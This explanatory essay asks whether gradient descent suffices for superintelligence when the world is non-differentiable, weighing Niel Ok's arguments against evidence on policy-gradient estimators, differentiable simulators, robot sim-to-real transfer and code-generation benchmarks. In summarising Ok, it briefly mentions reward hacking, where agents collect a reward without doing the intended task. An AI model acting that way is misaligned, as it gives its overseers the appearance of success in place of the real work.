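# Is gradient-based deep learning enough for superintelligence in non-differentiable environments?

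## The claim, its premises and the terms it depends on

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds systems out of neural networks, which are large mathematical functions that engineers fit to data. They usually do this by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to the network, each in the direction that lowers its error. Superintelligence means a system that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, and people disagree about whether gradient descent could produce one. Some writers argue that it could not, because it needs an error that changes smoothly as the network is adjusted, while most outcomes in the world are all-or-nothing, such as whether a proof holds or a robot stays upright. Others reply that gradient methods never needed the world itself to be smooth, or that the network only has to be one part of a system that also searches.

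### Networks, gradients and search

Boston University's *Neural Networks I*, a set of lecture notes, introduces neural networks by starting with regression, which in its simplest form fits a straight line to points. A line has two adjustable numbers, its slope and its height. A neural network has far more (billions, in a large language model), called weights, which are arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function, and the results become the next layer's input.

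Training requires a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's output is from the desired one. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, each measuring how the loss changes as that weight changes slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope and repeats this, often millions of times.

A network with two weights in a row, leaving out the nonlinear function, is enough to show one such step. Suppose the input is 2, the weights are 1.5 and 2, and the correct output is 10. The network computes 2 × 1.5 = 3 and then 3 × 2 = 6. With squared error as the loss, the loss is (6 − 10)² = 16.

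The slopes are calculated backwards from the output. The slope of the loss with respect to the output is 2 × (6 − 10) = −8, so raising the output a little lowers the loss by about eight times that amount. The second weight multiplies a 3, so its slope is −8 × 3 = −24. A change in the first weight is multiplied by the input and the second weight, both 2, before it reaches the output, so its slope is −8 × 2 × 2 = −32. Slides from Stanford University give the update as θ ← θ − α∇ℓ, where θ is the weights, α is the step size and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss. With a step size of 0.01, the weights become 1.82 and 2.24, the output rises to about 8.15, and the loss drops from 16 to about 3.4.

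Working backwards through the layers in this way is backpropagation, and the rule for multiplying the slopes together is the chain rule of calculus. Backpropagation is efficient because it obtains all the slopes in one backward pass. The alternative, described in the course slides *CS5720* (2025), is to change each weight slightly, rerun the network to see how the loss changes, and repeat this for every one of millions of weights.

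Suppose the loss is instead 0 when the output lies within half a unit of 10, and 1 otherwise. At an output of 6, the loss is 1 and stays 1 if either weight moves slightly, so both slopes are zero and the update doesn't change the weights. At an output of exactly 9.5, the loss jumps and has no slope. A function with points like that is non-differentiable. A jump also makes a function discontinuous, but a continuous function can be non-differentiable too, as the absolute value of x is at zero, where it has a kink. The case against gradient descent gets most of its intuitive appeal from pass-or-fail scoring like this.

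In many tasks nobody can supply the correct output, so the learner, or agent, has to act and observe the result. The environment is everything outside the agent that turns its actions into observations and rewards. A reward is a number that scores the result. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Reinforcement learning means improving a policy using rewards. Course notes from the University of Washington take the expected total reward as the quantity to maximise and call gradient ascent (gradient descent with the direction reversed) "perhaps the most obvious way" to do it. The first problem the notes list is that this quantity may not be differentiable, a textbook concern much older than the present dispute.

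The main alternative to following slopes is search, which means generating candidates, evaluating them, and using the results to choose what to try next. Cold Takes' *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* gives an example using tic-tac-toe. A random strategy plays against a copy of itself, a handful of its moves are changed at random until a new strategy beats the old one, and the process repeats from there. This requires knowing which strategy wins, but not a slope. Evolutionary search does the same with a population of candidates, varying them and keeping the better ones. Tree search, common in game-playing programs, looks at possible moves, then at the replies to each, and so on.

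### Niel Ok's argument

Niel Ok, then at Stanford University, argued against relying on gradients in a series of three essays in 2025. Ok's index page, *Writing*, dates them 30 May, 4 June and 9 June and describes its contents as rough ideas, so a strict reading of their wording should allow for that. The first two make the argument, and the third extends it to memory and the brain.

Ok begins *Notes on Optimizing in Non-Differentiable Worlds (I)* (2025) by claiming that every argument that neural networks alone will bring about superintelligence rests on one of two assumptions. The first is that continuous functions can learn the world as it is. The second is that a simplified, continuous representation of the world is enough to produce intelligence beyond the human level. Ok grants that networks alone will bring about superintelligence if either assumption is true, but argues that both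 are likely false. This framing is generous to the other side because it makes the dispute depend only on continuity, leaving out limits on data, energy or money.

It may also be too tidy, since Ok names nobody who holds the two assumptions and some arguments for superhuman AI mention neither. *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, a question-and-answer page from the site If Anyone Builds It, argues from past results. It says that gradient descent has produced the field's recent feats without anyone understanding intelligence, much as natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding anything. Such an argument may rely on one of Ok's assumptions without stating it, but somebody would have to show that it does.

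Ok challenges the first assumption with cases in which a small change has a large effect. A slight change in a motor command can make a robot slip, collide or break, changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and a proof is either valid or invalid. Ok extends the objection to world models (networks that learn to predict how an environment will change), which may interpolate well among situations like those in their training data but fail badly outside them.

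Ok disputes the second assumption, calling any smooth stand-in for the world a "lossy filter" and arguing that the details lost in the smoothing are often the ones an agent most needs. Ok's examples come from current practice. Language models train on next-word prediction, which suits gradients, but their users want reasoning and long-range consistency. Ok attributes hallucination and self-contradiction to this mismatch. Robot policies that work in a clean simulator fail on real hardware. Agents trained on an engineered reward engage in reward hacking, collecting the reward without doing the intended task. Models of safety-critical systems miss rare cases with grave effects. Ok regards all of these failures as predictable results of training on a smooth abstraction, whereas an engineer might call them bugs or blame too little data or a badly chosen reward.

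Ok then lists four traits that make a world non-differentiable, and derives from each a piece of advice for the designer.

| Trait | What Ok means by it | What Ok recommends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partial observability | The agent acts on limited, noisy or indirect information | Many agents with slightly different policies |
| Delayed and sparse feedback | Rewards come late and seldom, which hides the step that earned them | Judging whole strategies by their long-run results |
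| Irreversibility and sharp transitions | A single decision can destroy all later prospects | A diverse population, in which others carry on after one fails |
| Combinatorial and discrete structure | Strategies fall into separate kinds, with nothing halfway between a valid proof and gibberish | Mutation, which moves from one candidate to another without passing through a middle |

This use of "non-differentiable" is wider than the mathematical one, because only the last two traits concern jumps. When a pilot steers a boat through fog towards a harbour many hours away, the distance by which the boat misses the harbour varies quite smoothly with the angle of the rudder, so a slope exists. But the pilot cannot see where the boat is, and learns the result long after making the choices that caused it. Partial observation and delay make a slope hard to estimate, whereas at a jump there is no slope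 to estimate. The two difficulties may well have different solutions, and evidence that a method handles one is not evidence that it handles the other.

Ok concludes from the four traits that optimisation in such a world requires exploration that does not rely on gradients and evaluation that still works when feedback is rare, late or all-or-nothing. Biological evolution is the leading example of a process with both. Ok describes it as a kind of tree search, in which each generation branches into new candidates and selection prunes the branches. Ok's artificial example is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to programs and an automatic test determines which to keep.

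Five days later, in *Notes on Optimizing in Non-Differentiable Worlds (II)* (2025), Ok conceded that the physical world is "most likely" made of continuous processes. Ok attributes the discontinuity to the agent's finite resolution, memory and senses, which mean that it samples those processes at intervals and experiences them as separate events. Ok gives the example of a child who touches a hot pot and learns from one burn, although the heat spread gradually through the metal.

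The concession makes the argument easier to defend, because Ok no longer has to defend a claim about physics. It also makes non-differentiability a relation between a world and an observer, and so a matter of degree. A cook with an infrared thermometer sees a number climb where the child gets a single shock. Someone could therefore answer Ok by proposing better sensors or more frequent measurements, which would not have answered the original version. Better measurement would not help in some cases, since no instrument can show that a proof is 80 per cent valid, so the concession weakens the discrete trait less than the others.

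Ok also argues that if observations come as events, the agent's picture of the world should change in jumps, whenever an observation contradicts it, rather than in tiny steps along a gradient. Ok's *Notes on Optimizing in Non-Differentiable Worlds (III)* (2025) softens this claim. Small prediction errors lead to fine adjustment of existing parameters, and only large ones may change the structure, for example by adding a new causal rule. The fine adjustment sounds much like ordinary network training, although Ok has in mind local changes at the synapses involved rather than an error signal sent through the whole system.

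### The premises, numbered

The argument of the essays comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. The world an agent meets is non-differentiable. Its observations are partial, its feedback is late or rare, some of its mistakes are permanent, and many of its choices are discrete.
2. Gradient learning needs a differentiable world, because without reliable slopes it has no direction in which to adjust the weights.
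3. Continuous networks cannot represent such a world, and smooth substitutes for it lose what matters.
4. Gradient-free search, of which evolution is the best example, does not share these limits.
5. So gradient learning is not sufficient for superintelligence.

Two separate arguments lead to the conclusion. The first, from premises 1 and 2, concerns training and holds that gradient descent will not find the right weights, even if they exist. The second, from premises 1 and 3, concerns representation and holds that no setting of the weights would work. François Chollet, the creator of the Keras software library, made an argument of this second kind about deep learning in 2017. Someone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to rebut both arguments or deny premise 1, which they share. Showing that gradient descent can learn from a pass-or-fail reward answers only premise 2, and showing that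 a network can approximate a sharp boundary answers only premise 3.

Premise 4 is not needed to derive the conclusion, but it supports Ok's recommendation. It also guards against the possibility that rare feedback and permanent mistakes, which are hard on any learner, hurt search as badly as they hurt gradient descent. In that case, the four traits would describe a hard world without favouring either method. They cannot make intelligence impossible, since humans are bounded agents in the same world and still learn.

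Premise 2 is also ambiguous in two ways. It does not specify whether the function that has to be differentiable is the environment's response to an action, the reward, the loss as a function of the weights, or the expected reward averaged over many attempts. One of these can be differentiable when another is not. "Needs" is also unclear. It might mean that without a smooth world there is no gradient to compute, which can be proved or disproved mathematically, or that the available gradient estimates are too noisy or take too much computation to be useful. The second claim is about practice, and whether it is true could differ from task to task and change as computers get cheaper.

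### What "sufficient" could mean

The word "alone" in "neural networks alone" can exclude more or less, and the conclusion changes accordingly.

On the strictest reading, a gradient-trained network answers questions by itself, without searching, as a chess program would if it chose its move from the current position without considering the opponent's possible replies. Ok plainly denies that this is enough.

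A more permissive reading allows learned search, which a gradient-trained network carries out in its own activations or in written reasoning. For example, a language model might try an approach in writing, find a contradiction and backtrack. Nobody programmed a search procedure for it, and all its weights came from gradient descent. Ok's conclusion that neural networks "are not sufficient" covers this case if taken literally, but the three essays do not discuss it. Ok's earlier essay *Intelligence as Compressed Search* (9 May 2025) suggests the opposite. It measures intelligence as a ratio, I = T_brute / T_intel, where T_brute is the expected computation for a brute-force search through a space of possibilities and T_intel is the computation the intelligent system needs. If brute force needs a million evaluations and the system needs a thousand, the ratio is 1,000. The essay describes thinking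 as using computing power to search more of the compressed space that a learned model provides. This is compatible with gradient descent producing both the model and the habit of searching it.

In outer search, a procedure built by people calls a network as one of its parts. This is Ok's own proposal. *Notes on Optimizing in Non-Differentiable Worlds (I)* ends by saying that networks will "play a large part" in evolutionary search, because they are good at producing varied candidates, judging them and turning the environment's feedback into guidance. It adds that the search algorithms Ok has in mind would be impossible without them. Someone who expects superintelligence from a language model inside a search loop would agree with Ok about what to build, but differ over whether to call the network the engine or the tool. Ok's later *Computable Systems and Learning* (September 2025) also keeps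 a place for networks, describing training on simulated physics as one of the last frontiers for AI based on them.

On the remaining reading, evolution or some other gradient-free method would find the network's weights. If such a network became superintelligent, premise 3 would be false because neural networks would have been sufficient, but premise 2 could still be true because gradient descent might not be enough. Ok leans toward this reading in the second essay by calling for learning by jumps, but gives no algorithm there. Ok also never says that the networks inside an evolutionary search must be trained in anything other than the ordinary way.

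Ok's own software shows how hard it is to keep these readings apart in practice. The first essay cites it as a hybrid of evolutionary search and reinforcement learning, and *Structured Metacognition via 2-Level GRPO-Embedded Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Ok, 2025) describes it in detail. The system uses a tree search to control a text diffusion model, a language model that starts from masked text and fills in the words over several rounds. The model's weights stay fixed while the search looks for good settings for each question, including how random the word choice should be (a temperature of 0, 0.1 or 0.2) and which words to mask again and retry. A second model judges the answers. The paper works through one logic question and reports no benchmark score, so it establishes that the method runs but gives little evidence of how well it works.

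Before the search adds a new branch, the program samples several combinations of settings, compares each one's reward with the group's average, and takes a gradient step that raises the probability of the better ones. The loss is −Σ (Rⱼ − R̄) log P(sⱼ), where Rⱼ is the reward for combination sⱼ, R̄ is the group's average reward and P(sⱼ) is the probability of choosing that combination. The rewards are constants in this loss, so the program differentiates the probabilities but not the judge. Ok presents the system as a way to search a discrete space, and it uses gradient descent to choose among the discrete options.

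## What has to be differentiable for gradient learning to work

In reinforcement learning, only the policy has to be differentiable, as a few lines of algebra show. Premise 2, that gradient learning needs a differentiable world, is therefore false if it means that a world with jumps leaves no gradient to compute. If it means that the gradient exists but is too noisy or takes too many resources to estimate, it is true in some settings and false in others. Both points concern how a network gets its weights, so they apply whether the network is used alone or inside a search. They don't settle whether either would become superintelligent.

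### Jumps, kinks and steep slopes

A function has no slope at a jump or a kink. A taxi fare that goes up by 20 pence every hundred metres has jumps, whereas income tax has only kinks, where higher rates begin. In optimisation, a function is usually called smooth if it has a slope everywhere and that slope changes gradually. The height of a thrown ball is a smooth function of time until the ball lands.

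Kinks do little harm to gradient learning. The rectified linear unit, a very common nonlinear function in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, which creates a kink at zero. Networks full of these units train well because an input almost never lands exactly on a kink, and the slopes on either side are correct right up to it. Jumps are worse because the slope can be zero on both sides while all the change happens in between. A continuous function can also climb so steeply over a short stretch that it effectively jumps, and engineers call such functions stiff.

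Only one of Ok's four traits always involves non-differentiability. Partial observation and delay make a gradient hard to estimate but don't remove it. *Notes on Optimizing in Non-Differentiable Worlds (I)* correctly objects that an agent with partial information cannot compute a true error at each step, but the average reward its policy earns still has a gradient.

An irreversible process can still be smooth. Boiling an egg can't be undone, but the egg's firmness varies smoothly with cooking time. Irreversibility does often coincide with an abrupt change, as when a robot steps off a ledge. Discrete choices are clearly non-differentiable. There are no intermediate steps between one chess move and another, so the result can't change gradually between them.

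### The gradient of an average

Suppose a policy with weights θ chooses action a with probability π(a), and the environment returns a reward R(a). The expected reward is

J(θ) = Σ π(a) R(a),

where the sum runs over all the actions. The weights affect the probabilities and nothing else. R(a) is a fixed number for each action, so it doesn't matter whether the rewards of neighbouring actions are similar, or whether actions have neighbours at all. The gradient is therefore

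∇J = Σ R(a) ∇π(a).

An agent cannot calculate this sum directly, because it would need to know the reward of every action, including those it has never tried. But the slope of a logarithm is the slope of the original quantity divided by its value, so ∇π(a) = π(a) ∇log π(a). Substituting this gives

∇J = Σ π(a) R(a) ∇log π(a) = E[R(a) ∇log π(a)],

where E means the average over actions that the policy itself samples. The agent acts, observes a reward and multiplies it by the gradient of the log-probability of what it did, which backpropagation through the policy supplies. This is the score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE, the name in Ronald Williams's 1992 paper. Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018), in *PIPPS*, give the same derivation for continuous actions, with an integral in place of the sum.

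In a two-action example that can be checked by hand, action B earns a reward of 1 and action A earns 0. A single weight, w, sets the probability of B through the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), which turns any number into a probability. The expected reward is p, so its gradient with respect to w is the slope of the logistic function, p(1 − p). At w = 0, p is 0.5, so the true gradient is 0.25.

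The agent can estimate the gradient from samples by multiplying the reward for each choice by the slope of that choice's log-probability, which is 1 − p = 0.5 for B and −p = −0.5 for A. Half the time it picks B, and the estimate is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The other half it picks A, and the estimate is 0 × (−0.5) = 0. The mean is 0.25, the same as the true gradient, although the reward has no slope between A and B. With a step size of 1, an average update raises w to 0.25 and the probability of B to about 0.56.

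Programmers usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from each reward before multiplying it by the slope of the log-probability. This doesn't change the mean estimate, because the slopes average to zero, but it can remove much of the noise. With a baseline of 0.5, picking B gives 0.5 × 0.5 and picking A gives −0.5 × −0.5, so every sample is 0.25. Ok's own tree-search software uses this estimator, with the group's average reward as the baseline.

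The identity also applies to long episodes. The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of the starting state, each action under the policy, and each change of state in the environment. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't contain the policy's weights. As Parmas and colleagues point out, an action cannot affect earlier rewards, so the agent only needs to multiply each action's term by the rewards that come after it.

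The score-function estimator already follows Ok's advice for rare or late feedback, because it adjusts the weights using long-run results. The agent learns very slowly when nearly every episode earns no reward, since nearly every gradient sample is then zero, but this is due to a lack of information rather than a lack of differentiability.

### Two estimators on a jump

Some simulators can differentiate their own physics, and a pathwise estimator uses the resulting gradients. It treats each sampled action as the policy's chosen value plus random noise, calculates how a small change in that value would alter the simulated outcome, and averages these gradients across samples. In smooth settings, this is often far less noisy than the score-function estimator, because each sample's gradient shows which way to adjust the action, whereas finding that direction from rewards alone requires comparing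 several samples.

The two estimators come apart at a jump. Suppose a throw earns a reward of 1 if w + ε is at least 0 and nothing otherwise, where ε is standard normal noise (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and suppose the weight w is −1. The throw succeeds only when the noise is at least 1, so the expected reward is about 0.159. For any w, the expected reward is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below w, and its slope is the height of the bell curve at w,

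φ(w) = e^(−w²/2)/√(2π),

which is about 0.242 at w = −1. Raising the weight to −0.9 increases the success rate from 15.9 to 18.4 per cent, so there is plainly a direction to move in.

The pathwise estimator wrongly gives a gradient of 0, however many samples are averaged. Each sample is the slope of the step at w + ε, which is zero everywhere except at the jump, and the chance of landing exactly on the jump is zero. Because the samples have no spread, a programmer who judged the estimate by its spread would conclude that it was very reliable.

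For the score-function estimator, the action is x = w + ε. The logarithm of its probability density is −(x − w)²/2 plus a constant, and its slope with respect to w is x − w, which equals ε. Each sample of the gradient is therefore the reward times ε, which is 0 after a miss and ε after a success. The mean is the integral of ε φ(ε) from 1 to infinity, which equals φ(1), or 0.242, and this is the correct slope. About 84 per cent of the samples are zero, and the others average about 1.5. A hundred samples give a standard error of about 0.06, so the direction is clear.

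*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) gives general conditions for each gradient estimate to be correct on average in problems with normally distributed noise. The score-function estimate is correct on average if the policy is continuously differentiable and the environment's dynamics and costs, which may contain jumps, don't grow too fast. The pathwise estimate also needs the costs to be continuously differentiable and the dynamics to have no jumps, though the dynamics may have kinks. Premise 2 therefore holds for pathwise learning but not for score-function learning.

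Score-function learning requires the policy to act at random, and its gradient estimates can have high variance. Suh and colleagues show that this variance has an upper limit that doesn't depend on how steep the physics is. But the limit grows with episode length and the number of dimensions, and it quadruples when the standard deviation of the policy's noise halves. In the throwing example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would put success ten standard deviations away, so no practical number of throws would produce a success.

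Averaging over noise is a kind of smoothing, and someone on Ok's side could object that it just replaces a discontinuous problem with another smooth approximation. But every sample still comes from the original reward, including its jump, and the average is exactly the expected reward of the agent's random behaviour. The noise can still change which policy is best. In one of Suh and colleagues' examples, a ball strikes a pivoting bar and the aim is to transfer as much angular momentum as possible. The best hit is right next to a complete miss, so adding noise moves the optimum away from the edge. This safety margin is sensible in most tasks, but a task that rewards precision at the very edge would need less noise, and so more samples.

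### Contact and friction

Robots spend much of their time near discontinuities, because contact begins suddenly and friction changes abruptly when a surface starts to slip. Suh and colleagues compared the two estimators on several small simulated problems of this kind.

| Problem | What makes it hard | Pathwise estimator | Score-function estimator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Throw a ball as far as possible past a wall | A jump at the wall and a flat region | Stalled in the flat region | Found the best throw |
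| Hit a pivoting bar with a ball | A miss lies beside the best hit | Went over the edge and didn't recover | Settled at a safe distance |
| Push one block with another through a soft spring | Little | Did better | Did worse |
| The same with a spring 100 times stiffer | Very steep contact forces | Did worse | Did better |
| Move an object by friction | The object can slide off | Improved quickly, then got worse | Succeeded |
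| Bounce balls to a target with a paddle | Jumps at the edges of objects | Missed many balls | Succeeded |

Replacing every jump with a steep ramp makes the pathwise estimator correct on average, but it may still be wrong in practice. If the step in the throwing example becomes a ramp 0.01 wide, its slope is 100 and roughly one sample in 400 lands on it. These rare large values bring the average to the correct 0.242. In a batch of 100 samples, however, there is a 78 per cent chance that none lands on the ramp, and the estimate is then zero with no sign of error. Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias". Friction simulators run into it because a narrower ramp makes the physics more accurate but the pathwise gradient less reliable.

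Suh and colleagues mix the simulator's gradients with the score-function estimate, relying more on the latter when the two disagree strongly. They suggest that the difference between the estimators may explain why reinforcement learning had solved physical problems where methods that differentiate the physics had struggled.

It is less clear how much jumps matter in ordinary robot benchmarks. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, reran the earlier experiments and confirmed the bias in the friction and paddle tasks. In the stiff-spring task, they had expected bias but found that high variance explained the problem.

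They then used three standard simulated tasks: a pole balanced on a cart, a one-legged hopper and a four-legged ant. Compared with an earlier study, they made contact ten times stiffer for the ant and fifty times stiffer for the hopper. At each time step, their method took a weighted average of the pathwise and score-function estimates, with less weight on the noisier one. If the pathwise variance is 1 and the score-function variance is 9, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. If the estimates are also independent, the average has a variance of 0.9, which is lower than that of either estimate alone.

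This simple weighting gave the best results on the ant and the hopper without detecting jumps. Suh and colleagues' method, which is designed to detect them, had no advantage over ordinary variance weighting even after tuning. Either estimator alone struggled on the ant. The score-function estimator beat the pathwise one on the hopper but came last on the cart, so a gradient estimate that is correct on average doesn't guarantee fast learning. Stiffer contact makes forces steeper but doesn't create true jumps, which limits how far the result extends to worlds as abrupt as the one Ok describes.

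### Chaos in a differentiable world

Gradients can become useless even when every function involved is differentiable. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) traces this failure to the chain rule. The effect of an early action on a late reward is a product with one factor for each time step in between, and each factor measures how much that step enlarges or shrinks a small disturbance. Over 100 steps, a disturbance grows about 13,800-fold if every step multiplies it by 1.1, and shrinks to less than a thirty-thousandth of its original size if every step multiplies it by 0.9. In a real simulator, each factor is a matrix of slopes called a Jacobian, but the arithmetic is much the same.

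A system is chaotic when tiny differences in its starting state lead to very different outcomes, as happens in a simulated robot whose legs keep hitting the ground. Metz and colleagues measured this effect in a simulated ant. The loss varied smoothly with the policy's parameters over a few time steps but became extremely sensitive to them over longer runs. Averaging over the policy's random choices smoothed the loss again, but the variance of the pathwise gradients still grew exponentially with the number of steps, because individual samples had enormous gradients in conflicting directions.

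Parmas and colleagues had found the same pattern in a cart that swings up a pole. As they moved the policy's parameters along a line, the variance of the pathwise gradient rose about 400,000-fold. They calculated that an accurate estimate would then need about 400 million simulated trajectories, whereas their score-function estimators needed a few hundred. The score-function estimator avoids the problem because it uses the total reward rather than its slope, so it doesn't have to multiply a long chain of derivatives.

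Metz and colleagues tried several ways to train the ant by backpropagation. Backpropagating through all 400 steps of an episode failed to produce any useful policy, despite an extensive search over settings. Limiting the size of the gradients didn't help either. Stopping backpropagation after a fixed number of steps worked for a narrow range of lengths, but cut-offs shorter than that typically produced an ant that lunged a short way and stayed on its feet. Other researchers have spread the contact force over a short distance, which makes the gradients smoother but the physics less accurate.

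Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that doesn't differentiate the simulator, easily beat all of these attempts. Although its title resembles Ok's thesis, *Gradients are Not All You Need* recommends methods that still estimate the same gradient, but do so from the simulator's outputs, treating it as a black box. These include evolution strategies, which perturb the weights instead of the actions. In theory, such methods become less efficient as the number of parameters grows. Gradient learning therefore doesn't require a differentiable environment, and it can be hard even in one.

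### Relaxing a discrete choice

Discrete choices can also be made temporarily continuous. Suppose an engineer wants to remove unneeded weights from a network, which means choosing "keep" or "remove" for each one. With d weights, there are 2^d combinations, which is far too many to try. A relaxation represents each choice as a number between 0 and 1, follows the gradient, and gradually pushes the numbers towards 0 or 1. The alternative is to give each choice a probability, sample whole combinations and apply the score-function estimator. *What to Do When Your Discrete Optimization Is the Size of a Neural Network?* (Silva and White, 2024) compares the two approaches. Relaxation failed on simple counterexamples, since the slopes between 0 and 1 need not point towards the best combination, while sampling did well on small problems. On large networks, relaxation decisively outperformed sampling,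 even when the sampling method drew 100 samples at a time. Silva and White hypothesize that very large networks change the slopes in a way that favours relaxation. Their result is evidence against a general rule that smooth substitutes lose what matters, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular substitute will work.

### Robots that learn in simulators

Robots offer a practical test, because their tasks involve contact, noisy sensors and mistakes that can do damage. Most training takes place in simulators, where a fall does no damage and the program can restart. This avoids the problem of irreversibility instead of solving it, as Ok could fairly object. A policy that works in the simulator may also fail on the real robot, which Onoda and colleagues treat as a separate issue from whether the gradient is correct. Ok writes that such policies often fail catastrophically.

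Ace, a table tennis robot from Sony AI, is a strong counterexample. *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot* (Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues, 2026) describes training its rally policies entirely in simulation with Soft Actor-Critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The algorithm trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and improves the policy using the gradient of that prediction. The simulator supplies only samples, so training doesn't require differentiating the ball's contact with the racket. This is a third way of getting a gradient, and it depends on the kind of smooth, learned approximation that Ok distrusts.

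During training, the critic received the ball's true state, while the policy received a history of noisy measurements, as it would on the real robot. The policy chose a new action every 32 milliseconds. Conventional software turned that action into a joint movement and checked it for collisions, so strictly speaking, Ace is not a network alone. In April 2025, Ace beat three of five elite players (competitors with more than ten years of intensive training) and lost to both professionals it faced. It also returned balls that had clipped the net, a rare, abrupt event that is hard to simulate.

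A year later, Ace was beating professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that it played eight of them between February and April 2026, beating seven at least once and losing to the other. Those it beat included Miyuu Kihara, then 26th in the women's world rankings, and the Olympic silver medallist Miu Hirano. Five of the nine sessions were internal assessments without outside umpires. Hirano thought Ace could rank among the top ten women but only around 50th among men. Sony AI's improvements included larger networks, faster ball detection, stronger motors, and simulated physics corrected with data from real matches.

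Humanoid robots have had similar but less spectacular successes. *PACE* (2025) describes a table tennis policy, trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, that controlled a real 23-joint humanoid without further training. In *FetchMan* (2026), a humanoid learned to walk to an object and grasp it through imitation followed by reinforcement learning in simulation. The resulting policy succeeded in 73.3 per cent of attempts on the real robot, with no real-world data.

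*FetchMan* also reports two failures that followed design changes which made the environment no less differentiable. When the network that processes camera images was replaced with another, success at the full task on the real robot fell to zero, although the weaker version still had a 42 per cent success rate in simulation. Success also fell to zero when the policy commanded absolute joint positions instead of small changes from the current ones.

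Reported drops in performance from simulation to reality vary widely. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) cites drops of up to 24–30 per cent for policies that rely on vision, and lists contact physics, visual appearance and the dynamics of the surroundings among the causes. A common remedy, domain randomisation, varies the simulator's physics and appearance during training so that the policy cannot depend on one version of them. In *DexSim2Real* (2026), success at stacking objects fell from 88.5 per cent in simulation to 58.3 per cent in reality with plain randomisation, but only from 93.1 to 85.7 per cent with a more elaborate method. *Proprioception-Anchored Cross-Modal Pretraining for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Contact-Rich Assembly* (2026) reports an average of 93.3 per cent on real assembly tasks, 2.7 points below simulation. These two results concern transfer in general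 and aren't evidence for reinforcement learning in particular, but they show that training in a simulator doesn't always leave a large gap.

Ok attributes the gap between simulation and reality to training on a smooth abstraction. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, instead describes many smaller gaps, one for each physical effect that a simulator gets wrong, and warns that policies can score well by exploiting those errors. If the survey is right, methods that use no gradients should also do worse on real robots than in simulation, and some do. In *HuGo* (2026), a language model writes the high-level control program for a humanoid, which is not trained by gradient descent. The best programs transferred well, but some others succeeded less often on the real robot, mainly because contact and command tracking differed from the simulation.

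Ace is an even closer comparison because its serves came from gradient-free search. Sony AI first used a genetic algorithm, a form of evolutionary search, and later combined evolutionary search with a statistical model of what makes a good serve. Many serves that looked strong in simulation failed on the real robot. Sony AI greatly reduced these failures by searching for serves that worked across a range of simulated ball tosses. Engineers use the same remedy for policies trained by gradient descent.

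## Whether a continuous network can represent sharp and discrete structure

Premise 3 is that no setting of a network's weights could capture a world of jumps and separate options, because everything a network computes is continuous. Simple arithmetic shows that this is false for inputs of limited length. For inputs of unlimited length, continuity does restrict some common network designs, and it is still unknown how far written reasoning removes that restriction.

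### Chollet's paper ball

François Chollet describes neural networks geometrically in *The limitations of deep learning*, a May 2017 post on the Keras blog. A network turns its input into a list of numbers, which is a point in a space of many dimensions. Each layer then moves the points a little. Chollet compares the data to a crumpled ball of paper and the layers to the movements of hands flattening it. Because gradient descent needs each layer to be differentiable, the layers can bend and stretch the data but can't cut it.

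Chollet concluded that "most programs cannot be expressed as deep learning models". A sorting program, for instance, repeatedly makes a yes-or-no decision about whether one item is larger than another, and Chollet thought even sorting was tremendously difficult for a network to learn. He argued that programming, science and long-term planning were out of reach however much data was available, and expected extra layers to help only superficially. In a companion post, *The future of deep learning* (2017), he applied the same criticism to reinforcement learning and proposed giving networks the parts of ordinary programs, such as if-branches, while-loops and lists.

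### The forecast about code

Chollet's first post also included a forecast that anyone can now check. He predicted that nobody could train a deep learning model to read a description of a software product and generate the codebase, even with millions of descriptions written by product managers and the code that engineers wrote to match.

*Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on almost exactly this task. The model gets a product requirements document, a specification of the commands and functions the software must offer, and an empty folder. It has two hours to deliver a working codebase, and it succeeds only if the code passes every hidden test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 15 of 17 tasks, including a command-line framework and a parser for web addresses. In its two failures, it passed 505 of 507 tests and 308 of 320. Near misses were common among the other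 systems too. Of the 121 submissions that failed, 95 passed at least 90 per cent of the tests.

Some of this success may be recall, since the first 11 tasks came from well-known open-source projects that the models had very likely seen in training. The requirements are also much more exact than those a product manager usually writes, a criticism that *ICAE-Bench* (2026) had made of earlier benchmarks of this kind. Models did far worse with less guidance. In May 2026, *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues) gave nine older models finished programs with their documentation and asked them to rebuild the programs, but none fully reproduced even one. In January, the best system in *RepoGenesis* (2026) had managed only 23.67 per cent of a set of web services. These benchmarks differ too much to give a growth rate, but 15 out of 17 is hard to reconcile with Chollet's forecast that no amount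 of data would be enough.

The models in *Zero2Repo* wrote files, ran them, read the error messages and tried again. Their success is therefore evidence about a gradient-trained network that can search and use tools, and doesn't show what a network could do in a single pass. The software connecting the model to the computer also mattered. GPT-6 Astra solved 15 tasks with one version of this software and 12 with another, although each figure comes from one run per task, so chance may explain part of the gap.

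### Fitting a jump with continuous pieces

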